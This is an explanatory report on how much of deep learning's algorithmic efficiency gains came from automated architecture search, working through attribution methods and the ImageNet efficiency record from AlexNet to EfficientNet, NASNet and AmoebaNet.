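# How Much of Deep Learning's Algorithmic Progress Came from Automated Search

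## Measuring algorithmic progress and dividing it among its causes

Algorithmic progress in deep learning is the fall over time in the amount of computation needed to train a neural network to a fixed level of performance. It comes from better network designs and training methods rather than from faster chips or larger budgets, though some estimates also count better training data. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reported a 44-fold fall for one image-recognition task between 2012 and 2019, and published estimates for language models are much higher. People designed many of the parts behind these gains, and others came from automated search, in which a program proposes designs, tests them and keeps those that score best.

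No published study gives the share of the progress that came from automated search. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) excluded networks from architecture search because they expected such networks to scale differently from the rest. Any figure for the share therefore has to be calculated from measurements that researchers made for other purposes, using a rule for dividing a joint result among its causes. People want the figure as evidence of how far AI could speed up its own improvement. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, describes the extreme case as a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do the research that makes the next systems better researchers.

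### Training a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters. The basic unit is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products together with one more adjustable number (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve:

output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The curve σ is the activation function. One of the simplest is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so σ(x) = max(0, x). Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes in the outputs of earlier ones. The architecture specifies how many layers there are, what operation each performs and how they connect. Today's language models use an architecture called the transformer.

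As *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes explicit, the architecture comes first and training then sets the weights. At each training step, the network processes a batch of examples, and a loss function measures the gap between its outputs and the right answers as a single number, where lower is better. The chain rule, applied layer by layer from the output back to the input, gives the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The optimizer is the rule that uses gradients to update the weights. Plain gradient descent changes each weight w to w − ηg, where g is the weight's gradient and the learning rate η sets the step size. Adam, a very common optimizer that people designed, adapts the step size for each weight separately. Normalization rescales the numbers that pass between layers, which keeps training stable.

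Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. For image networks, Hernandez and Brown multiplied the operations per image, the number of images in one pass through the data, and the number of passes needed to reach the target accuracy. For transformers, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the rule of thumb that compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (words or fragments of words). A model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens thus needs about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

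Hernandez and Brown count only the final training run, which leaves out the compute used to develop the model. This omission matters for automated search in particular. One early architecture search ran 800 graphics processors for three to four weeks, or around 17,000 to 22,000 processor-days, none of which is included in the efficiency of the resulting network. The failed experiments of human designers are left out too. The count also misses methods that save time without reducing the number of operations. FlashAttention, a faster way of running a transformer's central step on a graphics processor, is a large practical advance that does not register as progress when measured in FLOPs.

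### Compute-equivalent gain

If method A reaches some level of performance with compute C, and method B reaches the same level with C/f, the compute-equivalent gain of B over A is f. A change that halves the compute needed has a gain of 2, or 2x.

Compute is a better measure of progress than scores, because equal gains in a score can represent very unequal achievements. Hernandez and Brown give the example of accuracy rising from 94.99% to 99.99%, which is far more impressive than a rise from 89% to 94%. Both gains are five points, but the first eliminates nearly all the remaining errors.

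The name "compute-equivalent gain" comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), who introduced it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to compare improvements made to a model after its main training. They measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, and the performance p* of a model that has the same compute and also has the improvement. They then estimate the compute C′ that the unimproved method would need to reach p*, and the gain is C′/C. Often the published results give only a lower bound. Toolformer, a small language model that can call on a calculator and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several tests of facts and arithmetic although GPT-3 had used about 20 times the training compute, so Davidson and colleagues record a gain of more than 20 on those tests. They warn that such a figure does not apply generally, because a model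 that gains 20x on arithmetic by using a calculator has not become 20x better at everything.

Davidson's procedure measures how much more compute the old method needs to match the new one, while the definition at the start of this passage measures how much less the new method needs to match the old. The two results agree only if the gain is the same at every scale, and for some of the most important changes it isn't. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the gain as a function of compute, f(C), and any single figure as its value at one chosen C.

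A little algebra shows where the dependence comes from. Loss tends to fall towards a floor as a power of compute. Write the loss above the floor as a·C^(−α) for the old method and b·C^(−β) for the new one. Asking the new method to match the old with compute C/f means setting a·C^(−α) equal to b·(C/f)^(−β), and solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is constant. If the new method has the steeper curve, the gain grows with compute, even without further inventions. With made-up exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, it grows as C^0.2, so a 100,000-fold increase in compute makes the gain ten times larger. Such a gain is scale-dependent, and a figure for it means little unless the amount of compute is also given.

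The measured gain also depends on how demanding the target is. An old method may be unable to reach a hard target with any realistic amount of compute, which pushes the gain of newer methods towards infinity, while an easy target makes their gain look modest. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the rate of progress Hernandez and Brown reported could differ by around a factor of ten between an easy target and a hard one.

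Researchers measure the gain from one part of a system by running an ablation. They remove the part, or swap it for an older one, and measure how much more compute the system then needs. Hernandez and Brown say that properly attributing their 44-fold gain would have required careful ablations of every feature of interest. They ran a few and otherwise relied on weaker evidence, such as what each network's inventors credited for its success. They point out that inventors have an incentive to stress what is new.

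### Automated search and three separate tallies

Neural architecture search is automated search over the layout of a network. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides it into three parts: the search space, which is the set of candidates the program may consider; the search strategy, which determines the candidate to try next; and performance estimation, which scores each candidate. A search for an activation function or an optimizer can be divided the same way.

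Barret Zoph and colleagues published one such search in 2018. Each candidate was a pair of cells, small groups of layers that a full network repeats many times. One cell kept the size of the image representation and the other shrank it. Each cell had five blocks with two inputs each, and for each input the program chose a source and an operation, so a candidate was defined by 2 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 40 choices. The search used reinforcement learning. A second network proposed designs, and its reward was each design's score after a shortened training run on a set of small images. The team then stacked the winning cells into a bigger network for ImageNet, a much larger collection of images. Other searches follow the same outline but choose candidates differently. Some mutate a population of designs and keep the better-scoring ones, some follow gradients, and some pick at random.

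Training every candidate fully would take too much compute, so search programs nearly always score small models after short runs. A design that wins under those conditions may not win at full size.

People, meanwhile, choose the search space. Elsken and colleagues note that prior knowledge makes a search easier but also introduces a human bias that can keep it from finding anything truly new. The idea of building networks from cells was copied from hand-designed networks that repeat one motif, and people usually decide how many cells to stack and how to join them. Many spaces also include skip connections, links that carry a layer's input past it, which people had already shown to work. Elsken and colleagues report a comparison by Esteban Real and colleagues on a standard set of small images. Reinforcement learning and evolution both reached a test error of about 3.5%, while random picks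 from the same space reached about 4%. Random picks came this close only because people had filled the space with good candidates. The gain from a searched component, a part whose form came from automated search, should therefore be credited to both the search and the people who designed the space.

Counting needs a further rule, since "a program chose it" covers very different things. Three tallies stay separate from here on.

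The question is mainly about search over designs, in which a program chooses the form of a component, such as a network's layout, an activation function's formula, or an optimizer's update rule.

Tuning is the automated choice of numbers, such as the learning rate, for an otherwise fixed design. Almost every modern network has been tuned to some extent, including the hand-designed ones. If tuning counted as search, the transformer would become a partly searched component, and the share of progress credited to search would lose its meaning. A hand-designed component therefore remains hand-designed when a machine later tunes its settings. *Automated Deep Learning*, a survey by Dong, Kedziora and colleagues (2021), draws a similar line by listing the search for activation functions beside the search for network layouts and putting the choice of numerical settings under a separate heading. The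 line is not perfectly sharp, as Elsken and colleagues acknowledge. A workable test is whether the program could have changed the component's form, as it can when it picks one operation over another but not when it only picks the width of a fixed layout. Automated choices about data, such as how strongly to distort training images or in what proportions to mix sources of text, also count as tuning because the program sets amounts of known ingredients.

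The third tally covers language-model-guided search, in which a language model writes the candidate programs or chooses the experiments, whatever the model changes. People disagree about whether this is a new kind of search. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released an agent that runs training experiments in a loop, some critics said he had rediscovered part of AutoML, the older field of automated machine learning. According to Fortune (2026), AutoML systems tend to rely on random variation or evolutionary algorithms, while the agent can read research papers and form hypotheses about what to change. Karpathy replied that architecture search had been far weaker. Human ideas enter this kind of search through the model's training data and the papers it reads, as well as through any search space people defined beforehand, so the human share of the credit is even harder to separate out.

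### Turning gains into shares

In a hypothetical case, a hand-designed step cuts the compute a job needs from 100 units to 10, a 10x gain. A searched step then cuts it to 5, a further 2x gain, for 20x in all. What share of the total gain belongs to the search?

| Way of counting | Hand-designed step (10x) | Searched step (2x) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the logarithm of the gain | 77% | 23% |
| Share of the added multiplier | 47% | 53% |
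| Share of the compute saved | 95% | 5% |

The arithmetic in all three rows is correct. For the added multiplier, the total rises by 19, from 1 to 20, and the searched step adds 10 of that by raising it from 10 to 20. For compute saved, the two steps together save 95 units, of which the searched step saves 5. The log share is log 2 / log 20, which is 0.301/1.301 in base 10 and has the same value in any base.

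A range from 5% to 53% is wide enough to support nearly any conclusion about automated search, so the choice of measure has to rest on something other than the answer it gives. One test is whether a step's share changes when the steps are reordered. If the 2x step comes before the 10x step and nothing else changes, the searched step raises the multiplier from 1 to 2, which is 1/19 of the total increase, or 5%. It cuts compute from 100 units to 50, which is 53% of the total saving. The two figures have swapped, although the searched step is as good as before. Its log share is still 23%. Because gains multiply and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the log shares of successive steps always add up to 100%, and where the gains are independent, no step's share depends on the order.

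Ho and colleagues also use log shares. They estimate a gain of about 7x from the transformer and about 20,000x from all algorithmic progress, so they credit the transformer with log(7)/log(20,000), or roughly 20% of the total. They also equate the transformer's gain to nearly two years of progress in the field. If efficiency improves at a steady percentage rate, an innovation's log share is the fraction of the period that progress at that rate would take to produce the same gain. Gundlach and colleagues also report their results as log shares.

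From here on, this report uses the log share, although it is the wrong measure for some purposes. It counts every halving of compute the same, whether a job goes from 100 units to 50 or from 10 to 5, and someone who pays for the compute may reasonably care much more about the first. The share can also change with the scale at which the gains are measured. If the hand-designed step in the example were worth 100x at a larger scale while the searched step stayed at 2x, the total would be 200x and the searched share would fall to 13%.

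### When the parts depend on each other

So far we have treated the two gains as independent, but real gains often aren't. Suppose the searched part gives 1.2x alone but 2x when the hand-designed part is already in place, and the total is still 20x. The searched part's share is then log 1.2 / log 20, or 6%, if it is added first, and log 2 / log 20, or 23%, if it is added last.

An ablation is always a measurement of the second kind, because it removes one part from the finished system and measures what that part adds when everything else is present. In the example, removing each part in turn gives shares of 23% for the searched part and 94% for the hand-designed part, which add up to 117%. The second share is so large because the gain drops from 20x to 1.2x without the hand-designed part. Economists have the same problem when they divide a change in inequality, for example, among its causes.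 Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* that when causes combine nonlinearly, their contributions need not sum to the total and often depend on the order in which the causes are removed.

The effect is large in practice. Gundlach and colleagues measured individual changes that separate an LSTM, the leading kind of language network before the transformer, from a modern transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted difference of 21.7x, but the measured difference at that small scale was 7.9x. In logarithms, the parts add up to about 149% of the whole (log 21.7 / log 7.9). They explain this with an analogy to cars. A Model T engine may run far worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, because nothing around it fits, so this test would overstate the modern engine's share of the progress. Multiplying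 gains from separate ablations or separate papers risks the same mistake.

Their remedy was to shrink all the separate gains in proportion until their logarithms added up to the measured total. In the invented example, that would give the searched part 23/117, or about 20%. A more principled remedy is the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which averages what each part adds over every possible order of adding the parts. The shares always add up to the total, and two parts with identical effects get equal credit. In the example, the searched part gets the average of 6% and 23%, about 15%, and the hand-designed part gets the remaining 85%. Erdil and Besiroglu used this method to divide progress in image recognition among algorithms, compute and data, because the credit for each factor depended on the order in which they substituted the new values for the old.

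However, computing a Shapley value requires measuring the gain from every combination of parts. Ten parts have 1,024 combinations, and each needs at least one training experiment, preferably several. For most components found by search, the literature contains one or two comparisons, usually made with all the other parts in place. When parts reinforce each other, as in the invented example, a log share from such a comparison is closer to the 23% than to the 15% and should count as an upper estimate.

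### What would have happened without the search

Even a perfect division of the 20x would compare the searched part only with the part it replaced, though there may have been other alternatives.

The economic historian Robert Fogel made this argument about American railroads in the 1960s. According to Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn’t Change the World?*, Fogel held that the railroads' benefit depended on what other transport was available or would have been, and he simulated the canals that people would have built without trains. By this reasoning, the railroads' value was their advantage over those canals rather than over ox carts.

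The equivalent for automated search is the best hand-designed alternative of the same time. In the independent case, the searched part was worth 2x over the old one. If a hand-designed rival from the same year gives 1.8x, the field would have reached 18x instead of 20x without the search. The search's lead is then 2/1.8, or 1.11x, and its log share of the total is 3.5%, compared with 23% in the plain calculation. If the rival had been equally good, the searched part would get no credit by this test, however many people used it. If an equally good hand-designed part appeared two years later, the search made the gain available two years earlier.

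The counterfactual test can be too harsh. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, discusses Newton and Leibniz, who each invented calculus. If either had never lived, the world would still have calculus, so the test gives neither of them any credit, which is absurd. The Shapley value gives each of them half. With the 1.8x rival as the alternative, the searched part would get about 13% of the total, the average of 23% if it arrives first and 3.5% if it arrives second. This is a sensible way to assign credit, but the debate over AI improving itself depends on how much slower progress would have been without automated search. For that question, the searched part's 3.5% lead over its rival is the right quantity, with 23% as a ceiling.

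The test can mislead if the two networks were trained differently. A searched network trained with a newer method will beat an older hand-designed one partly because of the method, which can easily matter more than the network. Hernandez and Brown found that replacing sudden drops in the learning rate with a smooth decline, while changing nothing else, often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. That equals or exceeds the entire 2x gain from the searched part in the example.

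## The image-recognition record and its searched last step

Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold figure was the first widely cited estimate of algorithmic progress in deep learning. It is a good place to start looking for search's share of that progress, because the last network in their series came from automated search. Their baseline was AlexNet, whose 2012 results on ImageNet set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. The ImageNet training set holds about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. When Hernandez and Brown trained AlexNet, its five best guesses included the right category for 79.1% of the test images (its top-5 accuracy). They then measured how much compute later networks needed to match that score.

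They took open-source versions of 15 well-known networks, including AlexNet, and trained them in nearly the same way. Each run used batches of 256 images and gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. They did very little tuning apart from smoothing the learning-rate schedule of every network except AlexNet. To get each network's total compute, they multiplied operations per image by the number of images, the number of passes through the data, and a factor of three, the usual allowance for computing gradients as well as outputs. AlexNet used 0.77 billion operations per image and needed 90 passes, so its total is 0.77 × 10⁹ × 1.28 × 10⁶ × 90 × 3, or about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. EfficientNet-b0, a network that Google researchers published in 2019, needed about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations.

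Five networks in turn took the record for the lowest compute:

| Network | Year | Passes needed | Operations per image (billions) | Gain over AlexNet | Gain over previous leader | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1x | | |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3x | 4.3x | 39% |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11x | 2.6x | 25% |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21x | 1.9x | 17% |
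| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25x | 1.2x | 5% |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44x | 1.8x | 15% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published gains, and the shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The total gain is equivalent to halving the required compute every 16 months. Moore's law, the long-run trend in computer chips, would have given an 11x gain over the same period.

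EfficientNet-b0 is the only leader whose gain Hernandez and Brown credit to architecture search. It raised the efficiency multiplier over AlexNet from 25x to 44x, a step of about 1.8x. That step is 15% of the total gain on a log scale, log(44/25)/log(44), and 44% of the added multiplier, (44 − 25)/(44 − 1). It is only 2% of the compute saved, because by ShuffleNet v2 training already needed just 4% of AlexNet's compute.

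The 15% share is fairly insensitive to where the record starts. If AlexNet's inventors had stopped training after 62 passes, when it had already reached 78.8%, Hernandez and Brown would have reported 30x instead of 44x, and the last step would be 17% of the logarithm. The share is much more sensitive to the other end of the record, because EfficientNet-b0 needed only four passes. With five passes, the step would fall to 1.4x and its share to 10%, and with three, they would rise to 2.4x and 21%.

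### The earlier leaders

The 15% figure would be too low if automated search had produced any of the other four leaders, but their inventors' accounts leave little doubt that people designed all four.

Image networks consist mainly of convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights, often 3×3, at every position in the image. Inside the network, the image has many channels, each a map of where some feature appears, and a standard convolution connects every input channel to every output channel. Much of the progress between 2012 and 2018 came from leaving out most of those connections, which Hernandez and Brown classify as sparsity.

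GoogLeNet counts as hand-designed, although its first author began by guessing what a sophisticated network-building algorithm might produce. The guess was made by hand and then approximated with standard parts. In *Going deeper with convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) report modest gains after only two rounds of changes to the layout. The design runs filters of several sizes side by side, after reducing the number of channels with 1×1 convolutions, which need little compute. They expected automated construction of networks in the near future, but balancing speed against accuracy in their own network still required "careful manual design".

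MobileNet splits each convolution into two cheaper operations: one filters each channel separately, and a 1×1 convolution then mixes the channels. With a K×K filter, M input channels, N output channels and an F×F map, a standard convolution costs K²·M·N·F² operations. The split version costs K²·M·F² + M·N·F², so the ratio of the new cost to the old is

1/N + 1/K²

For 3×3 filters and a few hundred channels, that is roughly one ninth. In *MobileNets*, Howard, Zhu and colleagues (2017) tested the change on a whole network. Operations per image fell from 4,866 million to 569 million, and top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first guess, fell from 71.7% to 70.6%. This is one of the cleaner ablations in the record, although it measures the computation needed to run the network rather than to train it to a fixed score.

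After that change, 1×1 convolutions account for about 95% of MobileNet's operations, so they were the obvious next target. ShuffleNet divides the channels into groups, applies each 1×1 convolution within a single group, and then shuffles the channels so that information can cross between groups. *ShuffleNet* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) also compares a larger version of the network with the mobile version of NASNet, which came from the cell search by Zoph's team. Hand design and search performed about equally in 2017, with ShuffleNet reaching an error rate of 26.3% using 524 million operations per image and NASNet reaching 26.0% using 564 million.

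Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) derived the layout of *ShuffleNet V2* from four guidelines based on timing experiments on a graphics processor and a phone chip. One is to avoid breaking a block into many small operations, because these run poorly in parallel. They criticise searched networks for doing this, noting that a NASNet block contains 13 such operations, while a typical hand-designed block contains two or three. Because they aimed for speed on real devices, a count of operations probably understates what they achieved, which may be why the 2018 step looks so small.

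### Gains that came from people

Hernandez and Brown say they suspect that the 44x efficiency gain came from sparsity, batch normalization, residual connections, appropriate sizing and architecture search, but they ran few ablations. All of these except architecture search are mainly human contributions.

Batch normalization has the largest published gain of the five. For each channel, it subtracts the batch mean, divides by the batch standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, added it to a variant of GoogLeNet that had needed 31.0 million training steps to reach 72.2% top-1 accuracy. With batch normalization alone, the network needed 13.3 million steps, a gain of 2.3x. They then raised the learning rate fivefold, removed two older components and adjusted several other settings, which cut the count to 2.1 million. The 14x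 gain that Hernandez and Brown cite comes from this last figure.

Whether batch normalization gets credit for a 2.3x gain or a 14x gain depends partly on definition. It made the rest of the larger gain possible, because the original network's weights grew without limit at the higher learning rate. On a log scale, 2.3x would be 22% of a total gain of 44x, and 14x would be 70%. These shares can't be applied directly to the record, though, because Ioffe and Szegedy used a different network and a harder target. Hernandez and Brown class GoogLeNet among the designs that predate batch normalization, which would make MobileNet the first leader to use it. The entire MobileNet step was worth 2.6x, and all of it came from passes that needed less compute, since the number of passes rose from 8 to 11.

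Removing batch normalization from a later network does not show how much it contributed either. When Hernandez and Brown removed it from ShuffleNet, they could not get the network to learn at all. Taken literally, this would make the gain from batch normalization infinite. The result is an extreme example of how a network's parts depend on each other. They suspect that the network would have learned with more carefully chosen starting weights.

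Hernandez and Brown credit sparsity with at least GoogLeNet's 4.3x, as a rough lower bound, because GoogLeNet's inventors named sparsity as their main inspiration and ShuffleNet's inventors credited sparser 1×1 convolutions. If ShuffleNet v2's 25x came entirely from sparsity, batch normalization and residual connections, that leaves 5.8x for the last two together. On a log scale, sparsity would then account for 39% of the 44x, batch normalization and residual connections for 46%, and the searched step for 15%. The split between sparsity and the other two depends on an assumption about GoogLeNet, and MobileNet's roughly ninefold saving per image suggests that sparsity's share should be larger.

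There is no separate figure for residual connections, the skip connections from the previous section that add their input to a layer's output. ResNets, the networks named after them, never led the record. ResNet-50 needed only 8 passes, but each image took 3.86 billion operations, so its gain over AlexNet was just 2.2x. The network was larger than the task required, and when Hernandez and Brown cut its depth by a factor of 1.4, its width by 1.2 and its image resolution by 1.3, it became 2.1 times more efficient. That would have put it slightly ahead of GoogLeNet.

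The proportions for this shrinking come from *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019), whose scaling rule enlarges a network's depth, width and image resolution together, in fixed ratios found with a small grid search. People devised the rule and a program picked three numbers for it, so under the separate tallies the rule is hand-designed and the choice of numbers is tuning.

### Why 15% is close to a ceiling

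EfficientNet-b0 is the baseline model that Tan and Le's search produced. They applied their scaling rule only afterward, to make the larger models in the family, so the rule played no part in the 1.8x step. The step still includes a good deal besides the searched layout.

EfficientNet-b0 uses 2.8 times as many operations per image as ShuffleNet v2, but it took less computation to train because it needed only 4 passes through the data instead of 20. A network's layout and its training recipe can both make it learn faster, and here the recipes differed. Hernandez and Brown trained the other networks in their common setup, whereas EfficientNet's figures came from its authors. Tan and Le's published recipe uses a different optimizer (RMSProp), a different activation function (Swish), machine-chosen distortions of the training images, and a method that randomly skips layers during training. For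 the comparison, Tan also reran the network with a shorter warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises gradually. He cut it from the usual five passes to one, which matters when the whole measurement covers only four.

Training settings could plausibly account for the entire last step in the record. In Ioffe and Szegedy's experiment, the changes made after adding batch normalization, mostly to training settings, cut the number of training steps from 13.3 million to 2.1 million, or 6.3x. Tan and Le credit their results to better architectures, better scaling and training settings customised for EfficientNet.

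The common training setup may also have held back EfficientNet's rivals. Hernandez and Brown list the final top-1 accuracy they reached for each network beside the figure its inventors reported. They reached 64.6% for ShuffleNet v1, compared with the reported 67.6%, 68.5% for MobileNet v2, compared with 72.0%, and 69.3% for a wider version of ShuffleNet v2, compared with 71.6%. These gaps suggest that the training suited the hand-designed networks less well than the searched one, though a lower final accuracy does not prove that a network was slow to reach AlexNet's level.

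Even the architecture was partly designed by people. Its main building block comes from MobileNet v2, and Tan and Le added squeeze-and-excitation, which strengthens or weakens each channel according to the image. Both were designed by hand. When Zhang and colleagues added squeeze-and-excitation to a ShuffleNet, its error fell from 26.3% to 24.7%, while its operations rose by less than 1%. In Hernandez and Brown's runs, MobileNet v2 used 0.33 billion operations per image, close to EfficientNet-b0's 0.39 billion, but needed 16 passes instead of 4. Because the two networks share a building block, the fourfold difference must come from some mixture of the searched layout, squeeze-and-excitation and the recipe, but the published figures do not separate their effects.

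Some of the training recipe should be credited to automation. Swish came from a search over activation functions, and a program chose the types and strengths of the image distortions, which counts as tuning here. Moving both from "training recipe" to "automated" would lower the human part of the step, but nobody has measured how much either contributed over those first four passes.

### Why the share could be higher

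By 2019, AlexNet's 79.1% top-5 accuracy was easy to reach. EfficientNet-b0 eventually reaches 93.3%, but a measurement that stops at 79.1% doesn't capture the improvement beyond that level. Hernandez and Brown also compared networks at 92.9%, the level of ResNet-50, and reported that EfficientNet-b1 needed a tenth of the compute of ResNet-50, which had appeared about four years earlier.

The 10x figure is somewhat uncertain. A summary published by OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown worked, lists the training compute as 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1, a ratio of 23. (A teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁶ operations.) But the published operation counts give a ratio of about 7, since ResNet-50 uses 3.86 billion operations per image over 90 passes through the training data and EfficientNet-b1 uses 0.70 billion over 71. The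 0.75 figure seems to omit the factor of three for computing gradients. The gain was probably 7x to 10x.

Not all of this can be credited to search, because Hernandez and Brown tested no hand-designed networks from the intervening years at this level, and EfficientNet-b1, unlike b0, benefits from the scaling rule. Accuracies that Tan and Le report make it possible to partly separate the contribution of search to the reduction in operations per image. ResNet-50 reaches 76.0% top-1 accuracy with 4.1 billion operations. MobileNet v2, enlarged by the scaling rule, reaches 77.4% with 1.3 billion, and EfficientNet-b0 reaches 77.1% with 0.39 billion. ResNet-50 therefore uses 3.2 times as many operations as the hand-designed MobileNet, which uses 3.3 times as many as EfficientNet-b0. On a log scale, the searched network accounts for about half of the total reduction.

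That half is an upper estimate for the period since ResNet-50 and cannot replace the 15%. It includes the effects of squeeze-and-excitation and any difference in training as well as the search, and it measures the compute needed to run a network once, not to train it. Still, a searched network's lead over hand-designed ones may well be larger at high levels of accuracy than at AlexNet's.

The result also depends on which networks were compared. EfficientNet was the only searched design included, although NASNet had existed since 2017. If Hernandez and Brown had included earlier searched networks, one of them might have set a record sooner and accounted for part of the gain now credited to ShuffleNet. Part of EfficientNet's gain could likewise have gone to a hand-designed network they didn't test.

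OpenAI tried to keep the record going with *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), a public list to which anyone could submit a more efficient network ("SOTA" stands for "state of the art"). The list last changed in June 2020, and EfficientNet is still its newest vision entry. The 15% therefore describes a period that ended in 2019, when the searched network had only just appeared and nobody had yet had time to design a better one by hand.

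### A statistical estimate of the total

Erdil and Besiroglu's 2022 study takes a different approach, which avoids dependence on a single target. They retrained nothing. They collected the published accuracy and amount of training data for about a hundred image networks. Most papers do not report total training compute, so they estimated it, for example from a network's architecture and the number of passes through the data. They then fitted one formula to all the networks:

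accuracy = S(C) × S(D)

Here S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, C is effective compute and D is effective data. Effective compute is the sum of the logarithm of actual compute and the number of years since 2012, each multiplied by its own coefficient. Effective data has the same form. If newer networks do better than older ones with the same compute and data, the coefficients on the year are positive, and their size gives the rate of algorithmic progress.

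Erdil and Besiroglu find that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halves about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months falls within that interval. Part of the difference between the two estimates comes from the choice of target accuracy. In Erdil and Besiroglu's fitted model, the halving time is 7.7 months for a top-1 accuracy of 60%, 5.4 months for 84%, and less than one month for 88%.

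Their Shapley values attribute a smaller share of later accuracy gains to algorithms. Between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101, a hand-designed network from 2016, algorithms account for 71% of the improvement and compute for 29%. Between ResNeXt-101 and ViT-H/14, a later transformer for images, algorithms account for 30%, compute for 45% and data for 25%. Epoch AI summarises the overall split as roughly 45% algorithms, 45% compute and 10% data. Within the algorithmic share, better use of compute explains 4 to 11 times as much of the improvement as better use of data.

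Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates can't be broken down further into individual inventions. Their formula has no separate terms for batch normalization, sparsity or search, so its time term includes everything that improved from one year to the next. They also assume a constant rate of progress because they have too few networks to estimate how the rate changed. Since they left out searched networks, their total is almost by definition a measure of hand-designed progress.

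Their estimate still helps test how much the 15% depends on its denominator. Halving every nine months over the 83 months from AlexNet to EfficientNet would give a total gain of around 600x instead of 44x, and a searched step of 1.8x would then be 9% of the logarithm. The share is 25% at the slow end of the confidence interval, where the total is about 10x, and below 4% at the fast end, where the total exceeds ten million. These percentages combine a step measured at AlexNet's performance level with a rate fitted across many levels, and the step should be larger too if EfficientNet's lead grows with the difficulty of the target.

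## Searched image networks against well-trained hand-designed ones

The searched step in the image record accounts for about 1.8x of the 44x total, or 15% on a log scale. That figure combines the effects of EfficientNet-b0's layout and the recipe used to train it. Later experiments, from 2019 to 2022, help separate the two. Several teams retrained hand-designed networks with modern methods, and others compared searched networks with random ones from the same search space.

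### How search found NASNet and AmoebaNet

The cell search described earlier produced NASNet, which Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) presented in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*. The controller, the network that proposes designs, is a small LSTM. Besides the 40 choices of source and operation counted earlier, it selects whether each of the ten blocks adds its two results or stacks their channels.

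The menu has 13 operations, mostly convolutions and pooling (which replaces a patch of the image with its average or maximum). Zoph and colleagues chose them because they were common in published networks.

The program draws each choice from probabilities that the controller outputs. After each trial on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories, it adjusts the controller's weights so that choices leading to accurate networks become more likely. The search used 500 graphics processors (GPUs) for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days. *SNAS* (2018), a paper on a search method that needs less computation, lists the figure as 1,800 GPU-days.

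On ImageNet, the largest NASNet reached 82.7% top-1 accuracy, 1.2 points above the best published hand-designed network. SENet, a hand-designed network not yet formally published, had also reached 82.7%, but it used 42.3 billion operations per image compared with NASNet's 23.8 billion.

Zoph and colleagues report that their phone-sized network leads ShuffleNet by 3.1 points. The lead is only 0.3 points over the better result from ShuffleNet's inventors, mentioned earlier.

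Training also contributed to NASNet's results. On CIFAR-10, cutout, which blanks out a square of each training image, lowered a small NASNet's error from 3.41% to 2.65%. That 0.76-point reduction is more than four times the 0.16-point gap between the best NASNet (2.40%) and the best hand-designed network in the comparison (2.56%) when both used cutout.

In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) kept the same search space but replaced the controller with evolution. Their program starts with a population of 100 random designs. In each cycle it picks 25 members at random, copies the most accurate one, usually changes a connection or an operation in the copy, and trains it. The copy joins the population and the oldest member leaves, even if it is the best.

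Removing the oldest member instead of the worst guards against lucky scores. Training is noisy, so a mediocre design sometimes scores well, and if only the worst were removed, it could stay in the population and produce copies for the whole run. When the oldest is removed, a design lasts only if its copies also score well when trained from scratch. Each run trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs for about seven days, or roughly 3,150 GPU-days.

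The resulting network, AmoebaNet-A, reached 82.8% with 23.1 billion operations, almost the same as NASNet. An enlarged version with 104 billion operations reached 83.9%. Real and colleagues describe AmoebaNet-A as the first evolved network to surpass hand designs, but they left SENet out of the comparison on the grounds that its inventors had used a different version of ImageNet. A lead of 0.1 points over SENet would mean little anyway. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, trained one network 100 times, changing only the random seed, and found a standard deviation of about 0.1 points.

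### EfficientNet's baseline and its scaling rule

Tan and Le took their search space from an earlier search for phone networks. The MobileNet v2 block at its centre, called the inverted bottleneck, widens the representation, filters each channel separately, and narrows it again. Their program scored each candidate m as

ACC(m) × [FLOPS(m)/T]^(−0.07)

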